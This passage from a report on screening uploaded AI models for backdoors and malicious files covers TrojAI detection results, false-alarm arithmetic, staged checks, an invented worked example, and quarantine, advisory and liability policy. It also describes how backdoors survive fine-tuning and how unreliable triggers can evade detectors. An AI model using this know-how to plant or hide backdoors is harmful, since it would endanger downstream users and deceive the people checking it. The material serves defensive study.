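Decision trees show how much a readable structure can help a defender. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. If inputs are uniformly random, about one in a million reaches the end of a branch with 20 different tests. A change that affects very few inputs must therefore involve an unusually long branch, either in the original tree or in the altered one. The defender can protect against such a change by following each input through the tree and rejecting it if its branch is too long,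 which takes no longer than running the tree once.

Backdoors that come only from poisoned data are easier to defend against. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that they can't have the protection that the signature checker provides. A model backdoored this way learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels on the poisoned examples. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's own training fails. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together, and when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

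The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers and that the poisoned examples resemble the inputs that will later activate the backdoor. A hub rarely has triggers before an attack, so the result is more useful afterwards, when victims' logs may contain some. It could help a laboratory that unknowingly trained on poisoned documents. The proof offers no assurance about mirefield, which controls the whole training process and could write a backdoor directly into the weights.

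### Why a clean result doesn't carry over

Even a perfect inspection would apply only to the weights inspected. Quantizing, fine-tuning or merging a model changes those weights and can, by accident or by design, bring out harmful behaviour that the inspected version didn't show.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning against each other. Defences made for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

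A hub therefore has to decide which checks to repeat when something changes.

| Change | What still holds | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy under a new name | All results for the files | Only the new description |
| New chat template or configuration | Comparisons of the weights | The changed file, and the model's behaviour with it |
| Quantized copy, even a faithful one | The record of which model it came from | Behaviour of the copy itself |
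| Fine-tune or merge | Results for the parents, as background | Weights and behaviour of the new model |
| Adapter | Results for the base model alone | The base model with the adapter applied |

If a model gets a bad result, the hub should also check every model derived from it that it can find, because a backdoor can survive further training, as the Sleeper Agents experiment showed. In an extreme case, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild a network so that it gives the same answers as before but standard training doesn't change it at all. A user whose fine-tuning had no effect would probably become suspicious.

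### Undecidable programs and unreadable weights

Software reviewers face a limit that is in one sense more severe. No program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a particular thing, such as send out a password. A checker that could do this could also determine whether any given program P that sends nothing ever finishes, because a new program that runs P and then sends a password would send it if and only if P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every P, whether P finishes.

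Checking whether an arbitrary program will ever behave harmfully is undecidable, which means that no amount of computing time would solve the problem for every program. A language model reads a limited amount of text and does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so a computer could in principle test every input. But with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10^4477 inputs of 1,000 tokens, and a hub doesn't have time to test them all.

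Code review nevertheless works fairly well, because a reviewer doesn't need a method that handles every possible program. Source code comes in separate functions, with names, comments and a stated reason for each change. If an update to a login program adds a check for a stranger's signature, the reviewer can reject the update unless the author has a good reason for the check. Reviewers do miss things, as they did with XZ Utils, but anyone who comes to suspect a program can read its source code.

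Inside a model, the same signature check would be an unlabelled pattern in the weights. Weights resemble obfuscated code in this way, even when the publisher hasn't tried to hide anything. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that ordinary training obfuscates a model in this informal sense. A package registry can refuse deliberately obfuscated code, but a model hub that refused unreadable weights would have to refuse nearly every model.

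## Running the checks on every upload

A hub that screens every upload will get mostly false alarms, even with a good scanner. Suppose a hub receives one million uploads, which would take about 400 days at Hugging Face's recent rate, and 0.04% of them are bad. That percentage is close to the share of malicious files that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face with ModelShield, but it is only illustrative, because nobody knows how common backdoors or hidden capabilities are. Suppose also that the scanner catches 88% of bad models, as Microsoft's did with fixed-output backdoors, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

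True alarms: 400 × 0.88 = 352

False alarms: 999,600 × 0.01 = 9,996

Only 3.4% of the alarms are real, and the checks miss 48 bad models. The hub gets about 26 alarms a day. If each takes a reviewer two hours, the hub needs six or seven reviewers working full days, and they spend about 59 hours for every bad model they find.

A perfect detection rate would barely help, since it would add 48 true alarms to the same 9,996 false ones. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more:

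| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,960 | 0.35% |
| 1% | 9,996 | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 26% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 78% |

### How many clean models a test needs

Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low rate. If a scanner's true false positive rate is p, the chance that it passes all 13 is (1 − p)¹³. This chance falls to 5% when:

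p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as about 21%, which would mean more than 200,000 false alarms in a million uploads. To show that the rate is below 1%, a scanner would have to check 299 clean models without a false alarm. For 0.1% it would need about 3,000, and for 0.01% about 30,000.

A hub could run this test on its own uploads without knowing which are clean. If 0.04% of uploads are bad, a random sample of 30,000 contains about 12 bad models. If a scanner flags 300 models in that sample, nearly all of them must be false positives, so its false positive rate is about 1%. The sample would also include the merges, odd fine-tunes and quantized copies that researchers' test sets often lack.

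The same test would show whether a scanner is usable. Tanveer's scanner labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it may help an investigator, but a hub couldn't use it to clear an upload.

### Hidden tests in the TrojAI programme

Measuring a detection rate is harder because it requires bad models that the scanner's developers haven't seen. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, built a large collection of such models for TrojAI, a programme that started in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), uses the word "trojan" for a backdoor.

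The programme's test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from small malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters. In each round, research teams received some labelled models to practise on and then submitted their detectors as software. The test team ran the detectors on hidden models, using machines with no network connection. The researchers therefore couldn't examine the hidden models by hand, just as a hub couldn't examine every upload by hand.

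The dominant approaches were trigger inversion and weight analysis, which looks for statistical signs of a trojan in the weights. One team's weight analysis subtracts a reference model from each model, picks the 25 tables of weights that best separate clean models from trojaned ones, and fits a simple linear rule to them. The table compares this linear rule with the best trigger-inversion result that Reese and colleagues list for the same round. The scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

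| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The two object-detection rounds are the most useful for a hub. The first used one dataset and two network designs. The second mixed several datasets and designs, and weight analysis fell to about the level of guessing. A hub's uploads are far more varied than the models in either round, so a weight classifier that does well on a set of similar models may fail on a hub.

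Trigger inversion held up better but can be very slow. Teams had ten minutes per model in the first of these rounds, but several existing methods took 50 hours on average. One team cut this to a few hundred seconds. Its program starts by trying to change every object the model detects in a picture, then focuses on the few that are easiest to change.

### Overfitting and transfer

Many detectors had overfit to the practice models instead of learning to detect trojans in general. In a 2021 image round, three successive submissions from one team did very well on the practice models and badly on the hidden ones. The next submission did worse on the practice models but better on the hidden ones.

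Detectors also transferred poorly. The test team tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two, and one that did well in its own round did badly in both others. One team's later detectors transferred better, but all these models were image classifiers. Moving a method from images to text took substantial new work.

Even thousands of models cover few of the possibilities. In one image round, analysts counted about 900 million combinations of the settings they could control, such as the number of classes and the type of trigger, and had results for about 300 of them. Across the programme, detection accuracy often depended on details such as the learning rate and training length, which uploaders choose freely and often don't report.

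### Trojans that nobody planted

In most of the rounds that Reese and colleagues examined, 4% to 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In one text round, this happened to 36 of 252 clean models.

One possible cause is a "natural" trojan, a shortcut that a model learns from clean data and that works like a trigger. For example, a model that classifies aerial photographs may learn that playing fields usually belong to schools. It might then label a military base with a football pitch as a school, and someone who knew this could build a pitch to disguise a base.

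The evidence that natural trojans caused the false alarms is mixed. Half of the 36 text models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, although the round used 11 datasets. In several rounds, the misjudged models had also received more adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately misleading inputs. Both patterns suggest that something about the models caused the detectors' errors, but neither shows that the models contained usable triggers.

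In a more direct test, analysts searched traffic-sign classifiers for small patches that would change the model's classification. The patches they found in clean models worked at most about 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked almost every time. The analysts concluded that these natural trojans were not distorting the programme's scores. The report's closing chapter nevertheless says that natural trojans often led to false positives, a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

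A hub should warn users about a repeatable failure whether or not anyone planted it. The warning should describe the input and the failure without accusing the uploader of an attack.

### TrojAI's results for language models

Detectors had both their best and worst results on language models. In a round with 12 hidden models, four teams separated clean from trojaned models perfectly. In a later round with 136, every detector scored below 0.6, perhaps partly because the teams had only 11 models to practise on.

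The perfect scores also didn't always carry over to less reliable backdoors. When the test team tried the same four detectors on 12 language models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, the worst result was close to guessing. An attacker who accepts an unreliable backdoor may therefore be harder to catch. However, detectors for an earlier set of question-answering models lost very little accuracy on weak triggers.

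Reese and colleagues call large language models "a security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them. The 136-model round supports a pessimistic view of the detectors in the programme. It is weaker evidence against Microsoft's scanner, which came out shortly afterwards, but that scanner hasn't been through a hidden test like TrojAI's.

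### The cost of each check

Hugging Face gains about 2,500 models a day. The table shows the estimated number of machines a hub would need to run each check on all of them, assuming one GPU per scan.

| Check | Time per model | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Static scan | Under a second | 1 |
| Dynamic scan with ModelShield | 12.3 seconds (median) | 1 |
| BAIT, model with a small vocabulary | 5 minutes | 9 GPUs |
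| BAIT, model with a large vocabulary | 40 minutes | 70 GPUs |
| Activation matching | 4 GPU-hours (assumed) | 417 GPUs |
| Slow trigger inversion, as in TrojAI | 50 hours | about 5,200 GPUs |

The figure for activation matching is a guess. One training pass over 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens takes about 10¹⁷ operations for a model with 8 billion weights, or a few minutes on a fast GPU. Repeated passes, running the suspect model, and holding all the training data in memory add to this. At $2 per GPU-hour, four hours would cost $8 a model, or about $7.3 million a year to check every upload.

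Checking only popular models would be much cheaper. Nearly all downloads go to 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories, or roughly 48,000, and running activation matching once on each would cost about $380,000 in total. Many of them would need a different method, though, because researchers have tried activation matching only on mid-sized language models.

### An order of checks

A hub can run checks that take little compute on every upload and save the more demanding ones for uploads that are popular, of unknown origin or already under suspicion.

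| Stage | Which uploads | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every change to every repository | Known bad hashes, static scan, chat template, configuration, signature |
| 2 | Every new model | Dynamic scan, test of the claimed base model, refusal test, rebuild of any quantized copy |
| 3 | Popular, unknown or flagged models, and a random sample | Trigger searches, self-feeding, tests with different dates |
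| 4 | Models with unexplained results, and the most popular | Activation matching, capability tests, review by a person |

Stage 1 can include simple checks of a file's structure. ModelShield, for example, flags files under 1 kB, files that fit two formats at once and files that contain an executable program. The last check might have caught the trojan that Mir2k attached to its GGUF models, if a hub had applied it to files of every size.

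A model would count as popular once it passed, say, 200 downloads. If new uploads follow the pattern of existing ones, about 360 of each day's uploads would eventually pass that threshold. The stage 3 checks would come too late for the first 200 users, so a hub might run the checks earlier on models whose downloads are rising quickly. The hub should also watch for attackers who target a few chosen victims with a model that never becomes popular.

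An upload should be labeled "unknown origin" if its weights match no known base model or if it comes from a new account with no verified identity. Many uploads from honest newcomers fit this description, so the label should lead to more tests rather than a penalty.

The random sample shows what the other rules miss. But a hub would need about 7,500 clean results in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.04% of its uploads are bad, even assuming its checks miss nothing. The hub could also have an independent team upload harmless models with planted backdoors, without telling the hub's reviewers, and count how many the reviewers catch.

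Reese and colleagues suggest a similar sequence, with fast weight analysis first and trigger inversion to confirm its alarms. Suppose the second check also has an 88% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first check's. It would then confirm 310 of the 352 true alarms in the opening example and only about 100 of the 9,996 false ones, so about three quarters of the confirmed alarms would be real. But if it wrongly flags half of the harmless models that the first check flagged, it would confirm about 5,000 false alarms, and only 6% of the confirmed alarms would be real. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence from the first.

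The sequence also lets bad models through, because a bad model that the first check doesn't flag never reaches the second. Popular models should therefore go to stage 3 even if they pass every earlier stage.

### Mirefield-8B-Chat goes through the checks

The results below are invented, but each is one that the check could plausibly give.

| Check | Result | What it settles | What it leaves open |
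|---|---|---|---|
| Static scan | No match | The files contain no known attack pattern | New attacks, and everything in the weights |
| Dynamic scan | Normal loading | The loading code did nothing harmful in this run | Code that waits for a certain date or needs Windows |
| Signature | Valid, by mirefield | These are the files mirefield released | Whether mirefield is honest |
| Base-model test | Matches the laboratory's model | The two models are related | What the extra training added |
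| Rebuild of the quantized copy | Identical weights | The copy is faithful | Harm that appears only at lower precision |
| Refusal test | 156 refusals, against 180 for the base model | The drop is real | Whether mirefield intended it |
| Trigger searches | Nothing found | Some kinds of backdoor are less likely | Triggers based on meaning, and unfamiliar backdoors |
| Activation matching | Industrial control prompts rank near the top | The subject deserves a closer look | Whether the model learned anything harmful |
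| Questions about industrial control | Much better answers than the base model | The model card omits a real capability | Why mirefield added it |

This upload goes to stage 3 because of its refusal test result and the uploader's new account. Without either, the hub might never have run that stage, which addresses the most important question.

The clean result from the trigger search is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Under the assumptions at the start of this section, it lowers the estimated chance of a backdoor from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 20,000, but only for backdoors like those in the scanner's tests.

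After the last result, the hub would need an expert to judge whether the answers could help someone attack a power station or are ordinary engineering knowledge. If they are ordinary, a corrected model card is enough.

### Warning, quarantine and removal

Hugging Face warns users about an unsafe file and advises the repository's owner to remove it. Once the owner does, the repository appears safe again. This works for an honest owner who uploaded the file by mistake, but a malicious owner can ignore the advice.

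A hub needs to match its response to the strength of the evidence. An unconfirmed alarm from a weight classifier justifies more testing, not a public warning, because most such alarms are wrong. Reese and colleagues note that weight analysis gives only a probability, while trigger inversion can produce the trigger itself, which is a much better basis for action.

Quarantine is appropriate when there is serious evidence against a model that a person hasn't yet reviewed. The hub blocks new downloads but keeps the files, so it can restore access if the alarm was false. PyPI already quarantines suspicious packages. Blocking a widely used model could break the software that depends on it, so the hub should set a short deadline for the review and tell current users what it is checking.

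Removing an upload is appropriate when it contains confirmed malware or a backdoor that someone has reproduced. Offering a repaired copy instead isn't yet safe, because TrojAI's methods often weakened trojans without doing much damage to the model but couldn't guarantee that nothing of the trojan remained.

The uploader should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision, and should normally see the evidence. An attacker could use that evidence to learn how to avoid the scanner next time. A hub can reduce that risk by showing the input and the harmful reply but not the scanner's score or threshold, and by limiting how often one account can submit new versions for testing.

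### Finding altered copies

Since a list of banned hashes misses altered copies, a hub could instead compare what each upload changed in the base model. If D is the weight difference for the bad model and E is the difference for another upload, their similarity is:

c = (D · E) / (‖D‖ ‖E‖)

This is 1 if the two uploads changed the weights in the same proportions, and near 0 if their changes are unrelated. In the earlier two-by-two example, the weight difference was (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5). A copy with a difference of (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6) scores 0.996, while an unrelated fine-tune with (0.5, −0.4, 0.3, −0.5) scores −0.05.

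The hub would have to undo any shuffling of hidden units first. Quantized copies are harder to match, because rounding to four bits can change the weights more than fine-tuning did. For those, the hub could convert the bad model to the common formats and look for files with the same weights. The hub should test a copy that scores high rather than remove it automatically, since its owner may have trained the backdoor out or may not know about it.

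### Shared advisories

Package registries share warnings through public databases such as OSV, which list affected packages and versions in a machine-readable format, so a company can automatically check everything it has installed. Model hubs could share similar lists that use file hashes instead of version numbers, because renaming a model doesn't change its hash.

An advisory for a model should also list the base model and the known copies and descendants, give the evidence, and explain what users should do. If the model contains malicious code, users may need to replace every password on the machine. If it has a backdoor, they need to know the trigger so they can search their logs for it, but publishing the trigger also lets other people use it. The hub could warn known users privately first, then publish the trigger after they have had time to switch models.

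A public warning about harmful capabilities or missing safeguards could help people misuse a model, so in these cases hubs could share the hashes among themselves and publish only the number of models they restricted and the general reasons.

### Signed results that others can reuse

If every hub and company repeats the same tests, most of the computing is wasted. A scanner can instead publish a signed record that anyone with the same files can use. For Mirefield-8B-Chat, it would need to include:

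- the hash of every file, including the tokenizer and chat template
- the scanner's name, version and settings, including random seeds
- the date, and the base model used for comparison
- the result of each check, including any that crashed or didn't support the format
- the scanner's measured detection and false positive rates, and the kinds of model behind them

A company that relies on the record still has to trust the scanner's operator, but it can occasionally rerun a check that takes little compute and compare the results.

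Uploaders shouldn't control which records appear. Otherwise mirefield could order ten scans and show only the clean ones. An append-only log like Sigstore's would make it hard to remove a bad result later, provided scanners have to log each scan before they know its outcome.

Clean results should also expire. A model that passed in 2026 may fail a later check once researchers discover a new kind of backdoor, and a backdoor triggered by the date may not have activated yet. A result that confirms a trigger stays valid for as long as the files exist.

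### Who should pay

The hub should pay for stages 1 and 2, which cost little and protect everyone who uses the site. Charging uploaders would discourage hobbyists, while an attacker who expects to steal money could easily afford the fee.

The later stages cost more. Giving four GPU-hours to each of the 360 models a day that pass 200 downloads would cost about $1 million a year. Reviewing 26 alarms a day for two hours each, at $50 an hour, would cost about the same. A single company has little reason to pay for all of this, because its competitors would also benefit from the results. A fund supported by the hubs, the large laboratories and the companies that build products on open models would spread the cost among those who gain most.

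If publishers paid for their own scans, whoever ran the scans would depend on them for income and have a reason to be lenient. The fund should choose who runs the scans and pay them the same whatever the result. Governments could contribute hidden test models, as the United States did through TrojAI. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations use a dedicated testing team or a certification body before they put a model into a critical system.

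### Who is liable

The person who plants malicious code or a backdoor is the obvious one to hold responsible, but victims may never learn who runs an account like mirefield's. If they don't, they will blame the hub, the scanner or the company that put the model into a product.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act generally protects a hosting service from liability for users' illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly once it does. A host doesn't lose this protection just because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. Otherwise, a hub might avoid scanning so that it wouldn't learn of any illegal content. It's less clear when an alarm counts as knowledge. An alarm with a 3% chance of being right probably shouldn't, but a trigger that the hub's own staff have reproduced probably should. It's also unclear whether a backdoor in a set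 of weights is itself illegal content.

Holding scanner operators liable for every backdoor they miss would probably end public scanning, since even the good scanner in the opening example misses 48 of 400. Holding them responsible for what they sign would be fairer. Operators who report a test they didn't run, or mark an unsupported file as safe, have misled the people who relied on them.

A company that sells a product built on a downloaded model is in the best position to limit any damage the model causes. It knows what the model can access, can restrict that access, and can monitor what the model does. It also chose the model and earns money from it, so it should bear much of the responsibility to its customers, even if the model passed every check on the hub.
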